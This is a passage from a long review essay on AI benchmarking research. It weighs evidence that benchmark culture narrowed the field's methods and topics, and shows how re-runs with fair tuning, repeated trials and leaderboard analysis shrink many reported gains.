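Xue and colleagues also found that papers presenting a benchmark or dataset grew from 10.07% of the total in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025, although their data for 2025 was incomplete. Researchers can evidently build careers on making benchmarks as well as on scoring well on them, which is some evidence against the view that the field rewards only higher scores on old tests.

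Xue and colleagues followed only a handful of datasets, which they picked as examples, and did not calculate a Gini coefficient for dataset use. Their count is good evidence that the favorite datasets changed, but it doesn't show whether the new favorites have a larger or smaller share of researchers' attention than ImageNet had.

### The benchmarks that companies highlight

Many of the best-known results now appear first in company announcements. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were mentioned by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release.

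The developers reported a few benchmarks much more often than others. AIME 2025, a mathematics exam for American high-school students, appeared in 46.8% of the releases, while the tenth most common benchmark appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Nearly three quarters of the releases reported at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge.

Counting benchmarks by name also makes them seem more varied than they are. The 15 most popular include AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, two years of the same exam. They also include MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and its translation MMMLU. Baack and colleagues classify ten of the 15 as at least partly testing mathematics.

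Nearly 72% of the benchmarks came from the previous three years, and 28.1% from 2025 itself. The average dataset in the papers Viswanathan and colleagues studied was about five years old when researchers used it. This suggests that turnover has become faster, but the comparison is rough because Viswanathan and colleagues gave popular datasets more weight, while Baack and colleagues counted each benchmark once.

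Developers still use some old tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists 11 commercial releases from April 2025 to March 2026, and eight of them came with results on MMLU, which dates from 2020, or on MMLU-Pro. Developers may also keep using a benchmark after it has been criticized. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report.

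Announcements also serve as advertising, so companies may leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly. Developers may therefore run more of the same tests than their announcements show. For 36 of the 231 benchmarks, a developer had helped create the test and then used it on its own model, which probably explains some of the variation in which benchmarks developers report. Baack and colleagues covered only one year, so they can't show whether developers used to agree more on benchmarks.

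Recent counts show a small set of widely shared benchmarks that changes every few years, along with a large number of benchmarks that hardly anyone uses. Whether attention looks concentrated or scattered depends on whether one counts the papers that use a popular benchmark or the benchmarks that have only one user. The evidence that the membership of the shared set changes is stronger than the evidence that the set has shrunk or grown.

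### Whether the Gini coefficient still fits

The Gini coefficient is a poor way to describe this pattern because it measures how unequally datasets are used, not how much researchers use the same ones. If ten papers in a field use one dataset and ten use another, the coefficient is 0. If two more papers each introduce their own dataset, it rises to 0.55, even though the share of papers using the first two datasets has fallen from 100% to 91%.

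*LAND* (2026), a study of datasets for brain-inspired computing, reports an inequality coefficient of 0 until 2015. There was only one public dataset, so anyone who wanted public data had to use it, and there was no inequality between datasets. The coefficient rose quickly once researchers had a choice.

Part of the rise from 2015 to 2020 could have the same cause, since researchers were creating many datasets that few others used. Koch and colleagues report that their trend largely held under other measures of concentration, so this cause is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But a higher coefficient doesn't by itself mean that people were using fewer datasets.

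The Gini coefficient can make research look more concentrated on a few benchmarks than it is. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers about models that learn from satellite images and can be adapted to tasks like mapping floods or crops. The Gini coefficient was 0.51, not far below the median of 0.60 for machine-learning tasks in 2020. Yet the papers used 401 benchmarks, the top three accounted for 10.6% of all evaluations, and 35% of papers used none of the top ten. The number of benchmarks that appeared in only one paper grew from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025.

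Corley and colleagues complain that nobody can tell which of these models is best. Defenders of benchmarks would expect this in a field without shared tests, but sharing a test isn't always enough. On the same benchmark for mapping cashew plantations, one paper reports a score of 30.1 for a model called CROMA and another reports 62.2, possibly because the testing methods differed.

General-purpose models also make the older measure of concentration harder to apply. Koch and colleagues sorted papers by task and measured concentration within each task, which made sense when most systems did one job. A language model can write code, answer questions about law and solve equations, and its developers may report results on a dozen benchmarks at once. A count of datasets also treats MMLU as one dataset, although it covers many subjects, and two years of the same mathematics exam as two.

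The meaning of "using" a dataset has also changed. A team that used ImageNet in 2015 usually trained its network on some of ImageNet's photographs and tested it on others. Language models learn mostly from general text, so MMLU may influence what their developers aim for while supplying little of the training data.

More useful measures would be the share of papers that use at least one of the five most popular benchmarks, how many benchmarks two typical papers have in common, and how long a benchmark stays in the top five. Collecting the data has become harder. Papers With Code shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera, though its old records are still public. Niels, an open-source developer at the AI company Hugging Face, is rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and compile leaderboards. Niels personally checks the agents' results.

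### Shared datasets and lost ideas

Even a perfect count of the datasets researchers use would not show that they had lost any ideas, because a paper that adjusts a familiar network, one that tries something bizarre and one that criticizes the dataset all count as the same kind of use. A count of ImageNet's users, for example, would not have shown the switch to neural networks. Researchers could also use many datasets without having a variety of ideas, because 100 teams could run the same network on 100 datasets.

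Koch and colleagues argue that heavy reliance on a few datasets can distort measures of progress. They don't claim to have shown that it drove out rival methods, which would require counting methods rather than datasets.

Their data is public, so somebody could check whether the tasks where concentration rose most between 2015 and 2020 also lost the most variety in methods. If they did not, the critics' case would be considerably weaker. If they did, researchers would still need to find out whether the concentration or the loss of variety came first, since a method that works unusually well on one dataset can make both the method and the dataset popular.

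## Counts of research methods and topics

Methods are harder to count than datasets because researchers must first decide what counts as a separate method. Almost any recent year will look uniform if all neural networks count as one method, and varied if every new arrangement of layers counts as its own. Some researchers choose a few families of methods in advance and search papers for their names. Others use software to group the words in thousands of papers into topics, then measure how evenly the papers are spread across those topics.

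### The variety of topics

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, took the second approach. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. From these, they selected about 89,000 papers in four core AI categories and added papers from other fields that used an unusual number of the same technical terms. A program then grouped words that tend to appear in the same abstracts into 750 topics. Klinger and colleagues removed the topics made of stock academic phrases, which left more than 550.

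They measured diversity in three ways, each with several settings. Entropy, *H*, depends only on how evenly papers spread over the topics. The Rao-Stirling index, *R*, also takes account of how different the topics are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad R = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, which is large when papers rarely combine them. Suppose half of all papers are about recognizing objects in photographs and half are about outlining them, and the distance between these topics is 0.2. Then *R* is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the second half were about proving theorems instead, at a distance of 0.9, *R* would be 0.45. Entropy would be 0.69 in both cases. The third measure, Weitzman diversity, adds up distances between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has. A field with nearly all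 its papers on one topic could score high on it if a few people worked on many unusual topics.

Entropy and the Rao-Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and stalled from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew and flattened earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI papers, with a different topic program, and with the same number of papers from each year. Diversity again rose and then stalled, and in some versions fell slightly at the end.

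They call this broadly consistent with a narrowing. That is a generous reading, because by their main measures AI research had stopped becoming more varied but was still more varied in 2020 than in 2012.

Klinger and colleagues' topics also mix methods with subjects. One covers pandemics and another covers recommending products to customers. If researchers apply the same neural network to both, they increase the variety of topics without increasing the variety of methods. Klinger and colleagues connect the early rise with the spread of deep learning into new settings. Over the same years, topics associated with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, lost much of their share.

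Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, studied 494,311 papers published in 41 conferences and 139 journals between 1990 and 2021. They sorted the papers into 150 topics and calculated the Gini coefficient of the topics' shares. It fell until about 2012 and then rose, so research grew more evenly spread across topics before deep learning became popular and more concentrated afterwards. The Gini coefficient measures concentration better across these topics than across datasets, because the number of topics is fixed and the coefficient can't rise just because many tiny new ones appear.

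Zhou and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the narrowing that Klinger and colleagues reported, but the two studies show opposite trends between 2012 and 2017. A likely reason is that arXiv was changing. Papers from after 2012 make up 94% of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues found there, and new users may have brought their own topics to the site. Taking equal numbers of papers from each year corrects for the growth in volume but not for a change in who was posting. Zhou and colleagues used established journals and conferences throughout, so their account of those years is probably better.

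### Companies and universities

Companies accounted for about 10% of institutional contributions to the AI papers on arXiv, ten times their share in other fields. To see whether company research was narrower, Klinger and colleagues compared 30 random samples of papers with a company author to 30 samples without one, each containing 1,000 papers from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse on every measure. Companies favored advertising, recommendation systems and making networks run faster on graphics processors, the chips used for most deep learning. Universities did more research on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

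This comparison sets a fairly small group of technology firms against universities all over the world, which would be more varied as a group even if each one were as specialized as Google. Klinger and colleagues therefore also compared 188 individual organizations, adjusting for how much each published. Companies came out narrower in most of the 18 versions of this analysis, but the difference was more than twice its standard error in only five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organizations, along with Google and Microsoft. There is good evidence that companies as a group publish on a narrower range of subjects, but only weak evidence that a typical company is narrower than a university with the same output.

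Companies could also narrow the field by influencing other researchers. Their papers received a little over twice as many citations as others from the same year on similar topics, and 60% of them had a university co-author. However, the share of AI papers involving the 15 most active companies fell from about a quarter between 2015 and 2019 to just under a fifth in early 2020. Klinger and colleagues say their analysis is descriptive and does not establish what companies caused.

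### The growth of neural networks

Koch and Peterson (2024) make the strongest claim about methods in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, where they argue that AI research has become a monoculture devoted to building ever-larger deep learning models at the expense of other approaches. Most of their evidence is historical and comes from interviews, but they also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for keywords from five families of methods. They then used a statistical program to estimate the underlying rate at which papers on each family appeared and when that rate shifted.

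Before 2013, the most popular family of methods kept changing. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, whose reasoning people can inspect, were popular in the early 1990s. Support vector machines overtook them in the mid-1990s, and more elaborate Bayesian models became serious rivals in the 2000s. In 2013 the rate for neural networks rose sharply, while the rates for the other families stayed roughly level.

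Koch and Peterson write that the other families "effectively faded away". They justify this in a footnote on the grounds that AI research was growing exponentially, so a constant number of papers meant a falling share. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted 2,445 papers accepted at five major conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A method with 100 papers in each of those years would have fallen from 4.1% of the total to 0.5%.

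A falling share matters because fewer of the people who review papers and hire researchers will know the method well, and most newcomers will learn something else. But a method with a steady 100 papers a year, unlike an abandoned one, still has specialists, students and working software, and it can recover if its rival runs into trouble. Publication rates show that AI research didn't stop exploring alternatives to deep learning, although the University of Chicago's *Cultural Evolution and Deep Learning*, a page about Koch's research, asks why it did. Newcomers went almost entirely to neural networks, but the older families of methods kept about as much research as before.

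Keyword counts can overstate or understate how much research uses a method. A paper may mention a support vector machine only as a baseline. Koch and Peterson's 14 sources are all conferences, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that journals gave more space to older approaches such as fuzzy logic and expert systems.

### Transformers and the language-model period

Narrowing has also happened within deep learning. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves. In the first, around 2015, neural networks largely displaced other methods in language and vision research. In the second, transformers, which relate every word in a passage to every other word, replaced more specialized networks. By 2022 transformers held the top five places on ImageNet, although their inventors had designed them for translation. *Demystifying the Evolution of Neural Networks with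 BOM Analysis* (2025) traces the same spread across 55,997 public code repositories, where transformer components appeared in language projects from 2018 and then in image generation and other areas.

*Citations Are Late* (2026) reports that recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, peaked at 43% of language research papers in 2016 and fell to 7% by 2022, while transformers rose from zero to 47%. This looks much more like abandonment than anything that happened to support vector machines. But the number of papers on recurrent networks would have held steady if the field had grown a little over sixfold. ACL, the main language conference, grew less than fivefold between 2017 and 2022, so the number of papers probably fell, though this isn't certain.

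The next change, toward language models and diffusion models, was faster. In Khanbayov and Kurban's count, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022. In 2025, 3,720 did, or 19% of the total. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, went from about 128 papers in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, grew at about the same rate as the field, from 5.6% of papers in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025.

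At ACL, the five largest topics took a growing share of papers, while the number of papers on several traditional problems fell or stayed flat. Machine translation peaked at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Xue and colleagues also found it flat or declining in their larger collection. Part of this is relabeling, since researchers who translate with a large language model may well describe their paper as being about language models. Xue and colleagues also report that attention moved away from improving network design and toward reasoning and agents. That would mean fewer people are looking for a replacement for the transformer, while research on transformers covers a growing number of questions.

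Some researchers are still looking for alternatives to transformers. State space models avoid comparing every word with every other, so they need much less computation to process long texts. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 3 papers on them in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 42 in 2025. Despite this growth, they made up only 0.2% of the papers from 2025.

The largest recent count, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), analyzed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, it compared pairs of papers and calculated how much their vocabularies differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average barely changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it fell almost linearly throughout the decade, if anything slightly more slowly after 2021. So computer science papers were becoming more alike well before ChatGPT,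 and language models did not speed this up.

Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the trend to the field's growing focus on deep learning and generative AI. But they measured all of computer science, and AI papers make up a growing part of it. If researchers in databases and networking moved into AI, the average pair of papers would become more similar even if AI itself stayed just as varied. Stock phrases can also distort such measures. Biomedical papers seemed to be converging too, but most of the apparent convergence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' roles.

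Language research has also come to depend on a few companies' models, which counts of methods would miss. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) lists the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to 2026. Nearly half of those published since 2023 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and 95% of these used one from OpenAI. A quirk of one company's model could therefore affect a large part of the field's results, even when the papers explore different ideas. For example, one team may use a model to label data while another studies how it fails. The kinds of failure that researchers study also change. In the ACL papers on language models' limitations that *LLLMs* (2025) covers, the share about social bias peaked at 26% in 2022 and then fell below 15%, while the share about uncertainty roughly doubled.

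### Rewards for record scores as a cause

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped create the monoculture by changing which research was safe to do. Once a good conference expects a state-of-the-art score, the easiest way to get one is to slightly change the method that holds the record. Someone who starts from a support vector machine has to make up the whole difference in score before having anything to publish. Koch and Peterson add that tables of scores displaced learning curves, which plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that could learn from little data got credit for it.

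Benchmarks alone can't explain what happened in 2013. By Koch and Peterson's own account, benchmarks had organized the field since the late 1980s, and several families of methods then flourished side by side for about 25 years. Koch and Peterson argue that computers and datasets had been too small for any family to far outperform the others, and that peer review and theory still rewarded other qualities, such as simplicity. The later version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls the relationship between benchmarks and large networks a "symbiosis". Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that people had trouble judging them in any other way.

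This account is reasonable, but the publication rates support only part of it. They show that papers on neural networks multiplied, but not how many of those papers made small changes to the leading method or whether their authors would have tried something bolder under different rules.

Koch and Peterson believe that the field made its most dramatic progress largely because it accepted narrow, outside measures of success, a concession that critics of benchmarks tend to leave out. Anyone can check a benchmark score quickly, while theory and peer review are slow, and relying less on the slow tests let the field move faster than ever before. They call it "unanswerable" whether monocultures are better or worse than basic science at building knowledge. If they are right about the speed, a reform that preserved more variety would probably have slowed progress, at least for a while.

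### Rival explanations

Graphics processors are the most obvious alternative explanation for the narrowing. The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had nearly the same design as one from 1989, and its makers' main advance was to train a much larger version on these chips. Other families of methods gained far less from the chips, or from the large datasets that appeared at about the same time. Hardware can also hold a method back when no leaderboard is involved. Fishman and Hancox-Li give the example of spiking networks, whose units respond only when their inputs change. Researchers have known about them since the 1990s, and they use much less energy, but they never caught on, largely because ordinary computers run them badly.

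Company money better explains why neural networks stayed dominant than why they took over. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government. Google started its deep learning group in 2011, but Facebook opened its AI lab in 2013 and Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after neural networks had begun to take over.

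The hardest alternative explanation to dismiss is that deep learning worked better and would have become dominant without leaderboards. Research on other technologies has narrowed without them. Klinger and colleagues mention the combustion engine and the light-water nuclear reactor, and they cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers crowd into the dominant technology even though society would gain from continued work on an alternative.

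Other sciences offer a partial comparison because most judge work mainly by peer review. *From inference to prediction* (2026) examines the machine-learning techniques scientists used between 1990 and 2025. Many scientists adopted deep learning after 2015, so its spread did not depend on competition for benchmark records. But logistic regression, a simple statistical method, was still the most common technique overall, at 11% of the total, compared with 4% for deep learning. Scientists who want to explain their data may have good reasons to keep using logistic regression, but many also have small datasets and few graphics processors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of benchmarks.

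These explanations overlap. Chips and data made networks work better, benchmarks made the improvement visible, and the visible improvement attracted money. Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers switched to networks because the scores taught them something true, or whether some kept adjusting networks because high scores were rewarded, while believing that another approach had more promise. The number of papers would look the same in both cases, so other data would be needed to tell them apart.

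| Possible main cause | Where older methods should have lost the most ground | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for record scores | Tasks and conferences where a paper needed a record to get in | Rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and the date each task got a leaderboard |
| Graphics processors | Labs that bought them early | Computing budgets by lab and year |
| Large datasets | Tasks whose datasets grew most | Dataset sizes by task and year |
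| Company spending | Groups that gained company funding or co-authors | Funding records and job histories |
| Better performance | Tasks that networks won by a wide margin | Old and new methods run with equal tuning and computing power |

The dates of leaderboards look especially useful because graphics processors became cheaper for everyone at about the same time, while different tasks got leaderboards in different years. If older methods declined soon after a leaderboard appeared, whatever the year, that would support Koch and Peterson's explanation. But people tend to build leaderboards for tasks that are already attracting attention, so the comparison would have to include equally popular tasks without leaderboards.

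Tasks on which neural networks outperformed older methods only narrowly, or not at all, would also be informative. If researchers dropped the older methods there as quickly as they did in image recognition, better performance can't fully explain the change. Published scores don't reliably show which tasks these are, because researchers usually tune a new method more carefully than the old one they compare it with.

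## Experiments that re-run published results

Machine-learning papers usually compare a new method with older ones on the same benchmark, but the comparison is often uneven. Nearly every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how much the program adjusts a network after each batch of examples. Searching for good settings, called tuning, can raise a score more than a new idea does, so a new method has an unfair advantage if researchers tune the older ones less.

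To find out where a gain came from, researchers have to re-run the old and new methods under the same conditions. These experiments matter most for the incrementalism claim, because rewarding small gains is hard to defend if the gains were never real.

### Old methods, properly tuned

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs of recurrent network: the LSTM, which dates from 1997; the recurrent highway network, a new design that had recently achieved state-of-the-art results; and NAS, which came from an automated search through thousands of candidates. Melis and colleagues gave each design about 24 million adjustable parameters and used the same program to tune its settings, which took about 1,500 trials in one case.

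The table gives test results on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The scores are perplexities, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Design | Earlier published result (24–28 million parameters) | After the same tuning for all |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

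Melis and colleagues estimated that a difference of 1.0 is too large to be due to chance, so the LSTM, the oldest design, went from last place to first. They think the highway network improved less because its inventors had already tuned it well. On a second collection of text, the LSTM led by a wider margin. On a third, the designs were nearly level and none matched the record, but Melis and colleagues had trained them for only about a tenth as long as the record-holding model.

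The automated search had chosen NAS for its performance on Penn Treebank, and NAS fell further behind the LSTM on the second dataset. Melis and colleagues suspect that NAS had adapted to Penn Treebank. Similarly, research agents now find gains that fail on held-out tests.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which helps in finding a face or a product in a large collection. By 2019, papers often claimed more than twice the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) re-ran 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 on three standard datasets. Every method started from the same network and got 50 rounds of automatic tuning, without access to the test images. The paper then trained each method ten times with its best settings and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor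 belonged to the same category.

| Method | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet loss | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |

None of the 14 methods beat contrastive loss by more than 4 points on any dataset, and on birds it came first.

The huge gains in the papers had several mundane causes. Many papers seem to have copied their scores for the old methods from a 2016 paper, whose version of contrastive loss used only a tiny part of the information in each batch. A widely cited 2017 paper used a stronger network than competing papers. Before any metric learning, that network matched 48.7% of the birds, compared with 41.1% for the network the other papers used. Most papers also chose their settings using test scores.

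Using the same conditions for every method could make the re-run unfair to some of them. FastAP, a method from 2019, did poorly in the main runs but caught up with the rest when Musgrave and colleagues used larger batches on the bird dataset. However, this kind of unfairness is unlikely to have hidden a doubling of accuracy across the field.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural networks for recommending films, articles or products, all from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, and could reproduce only seven. Simple methods, such as suggesting what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method. On one dataset, recommending the same popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network.

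Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tuned the simple methods, with 35 trials each, but ran the neural networks with the settings that their inventors had reported as best. This probably didn't put the networks at much of a disadvantage, since the inventors had tuned them on the same data. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural networks.

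These results cast doubt on reported gains in recommendation and metric learning. But people tend to re-examine a field when they already suspect that something is wrong with it, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of gains across machine learning would disappear if re-tested.

### Claims of faster training

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Most developers of language models use AdamW, and many papers have claimed that a replacement would train a model 1.4 to 2 times faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW against ten rivals on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Several of the earlier papers had used AdamW with settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, as large a speedup as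 most of the papers had claimed for a new optimizer.

With every optimizer thoroughly tuned, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best were about 1.3 times as fast on small models and about 1.1 times as fast on the largest. The fastest optimizers all treat a layer's parameters as a matrix instead of adjusting each number separately.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed the shrinkage in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. Thorough tuning is impractical for large models, so researchers often tune small ones and use a rule to calculate settings for larger ones. Three matrix optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when the rules were tailored to each optimizer, but the advantage quickly vanished with the wrong rules. Wen and colleagues' lowest figure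 also comes from models trained on eight times the standard amount of data, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in a language model's final error can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated computing power needed to reach it. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked some of the optimizers differently again, and Wen and colleagues think this is largely because it used smaller batches. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune to make AdamW a strong baseline.

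So a re-run can understate a new method as easily as the original paper overstated it. The matrix optimizers seem to be a real improvement. Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, was trained with a version of one of them.

### Reinforcement learning for mathematics

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model attempts problems and gets a reward for each correct answer. In early 2025, many groups reported large gains from this method on mathematics tests. One of the most popular tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points.

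In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested released models under standard conditions without repeating the training, running each small exam ten times. One popular starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The developers of Open-RS, three models built on it, had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests. In the new runs these models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, not a significant improvement. Differences in hardware alone could change a model's score by up to 8%.

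DeepScaleR, built on the same starting model, did hold up. It averaged 37.0% on AIME 2024 and scored 30.3% on the 2025 exam, where the starting model scored 22.3%.

Reinforcement learning also clearly helped models with little prior training in answering questions. It raised one such model's score on the MATH500 test from 64.3% to 79.4%, though the original developer's own training had reached 82.9%. The same model gained 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on AIME 2025, which suggests that some of its progress was specific to the older exam.

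Training on worked solutions from larger models gave more dependable gains. In one case it raised a model's score from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. So the benchmarks that had made useless changes look good could also identify useful ones if researchers ran them enough times.

Some recent work is more careful. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) bases its main comparison of reinforcement-learning methods on one random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. But it also repeats the training with three seeds for two models, and the gains persist. This one example doesn't show that practice has improved generally.

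### The best of ten equal entries

Noisy scores can create a false record without any dishonesty or poor tuning. Suppose ten entries are equally good, and each gets a score equal to its true level plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The entry with the highest score will usually have been lucky, and its expected lead over its own true level is

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 10\,x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^9\,dx \approx 1.54\,\sigma$$

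Here $\varphi(x)$ is the bell curve for the winner's noise, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that another entry's noise is below $x$. The noise of all nine other entries must be below $x$, which gives the ninth power, and any of the ten entries may win, which gives the factor of 10. The expected lead is 0.56$\sigma$ for two entries, 2.0$\sigma$ for 27 and 2.25$\sigma$ for 50.

On AIME 2024, the starting model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Without improving the model, someone who ran it ten times and reported the best run could expect about 28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8 = 36.1%, which is nearly as high as DeepScaleR's average.

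ImageNet's 2012 contest was much less vulnerable to luck because it had 100,000 test images. At an error rate of about 25%, the random choice of images gives a standard deviation of only 0.14 percentage points. The best of ten equally good entries would therefore gain about 0.2 points by chance, while the winner that year led by about 10 points.

### Private testing in Chatbot Arena

On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win about 64% of the time.

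*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies could test many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025. The researchers saw no private versions from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

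*The Leaderboard Illusion* entered two identical copies of a model on LMArena's leaderboard. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that both scores had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but noise that can move a model past four competitors still gives an advantage to a company that enters several copies and keeps the best score.

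The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but in another they report about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena replied that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

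LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 50 equal versions and a standard error of 5 points, the formula above gives 2.25 × 5, or about 11 points. But companies usually test versions that differ, so they may also find one that voters really prefer, and new votes would not remove that part of the gain. LMArena considers this a benefit because the leaderboard helps companies identify their best models.

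Whether it helps to train a model on Arena conversations depends on how well Arena votes reflect quality. Singh and colleagues found that adding these conversations to a model's training data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result may not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge.

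LMArena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It had published its testing policy in March 2024, and it said any developer could enter as many versions as the site had capacity for. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

### What happens when thousands of people reuse a test set

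Researchers use published benchmark scores to design their next method, whereas best-of-many selection assumes that all entries exist before anyone sees the scores. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the usual statistical guarantee no longer holds when researchers reuse scores this way, and they should ideally leave the test set untouched until the end.

The size of the possible error depends heavily on how people choose their comparisons. Suppose a test has $n$ = 10,000 items and researchers make $k$ = 1,000 comparisons. With constants omitted, the two cases are

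$$\text{fixed in advance: } \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{n}} \approx 2.6\% \qquad \text{worst case, each using earlier scores: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \approx 32\%$$

If researchers fix the comparisons in advance, the chance that a given score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ falls quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows, roughly as $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that at least one of $k$ scores is that wrong is at most $k$ times as large. A modest increase in $\varepsilon$ cancels the factor of $k$, so only the logarithm of $k$ appears in the formula. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the error scale only from 2.6% to 3.7%.

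An invented example shows how the worst case can arise. Suppose the 10,000 items are yes-or-no questions and 1,000 programs answer them at random. Each program's true accuracy is 50%, but by luck its score will typically be off by about 0.4 points. If a researcher picks the highest-scoring program, its score will be about 51.6%.

A more devious researcher looks at all the scores and reverses every answer from each program that scored below 50%. The programs now score about 50.4% on average. The researcher then combines them by majority vote. On a typical question, about 504 of the 1,000 votes are right, give or take 16, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. On new questions, it would be right half the time. Each program's advantage over chance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and combining $k$ programs multiplies it by $\sqrt{k}$, which gives the worst-case formula.

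Researchers do adjust their methods after seeing scores, though they don't usually behave like this. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set as common practice. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) mentions a "lingering suspicion" that deep learning's successes on ImageNet and similar datasets were partly due to this kind of test set reuse.

### New test images for old models

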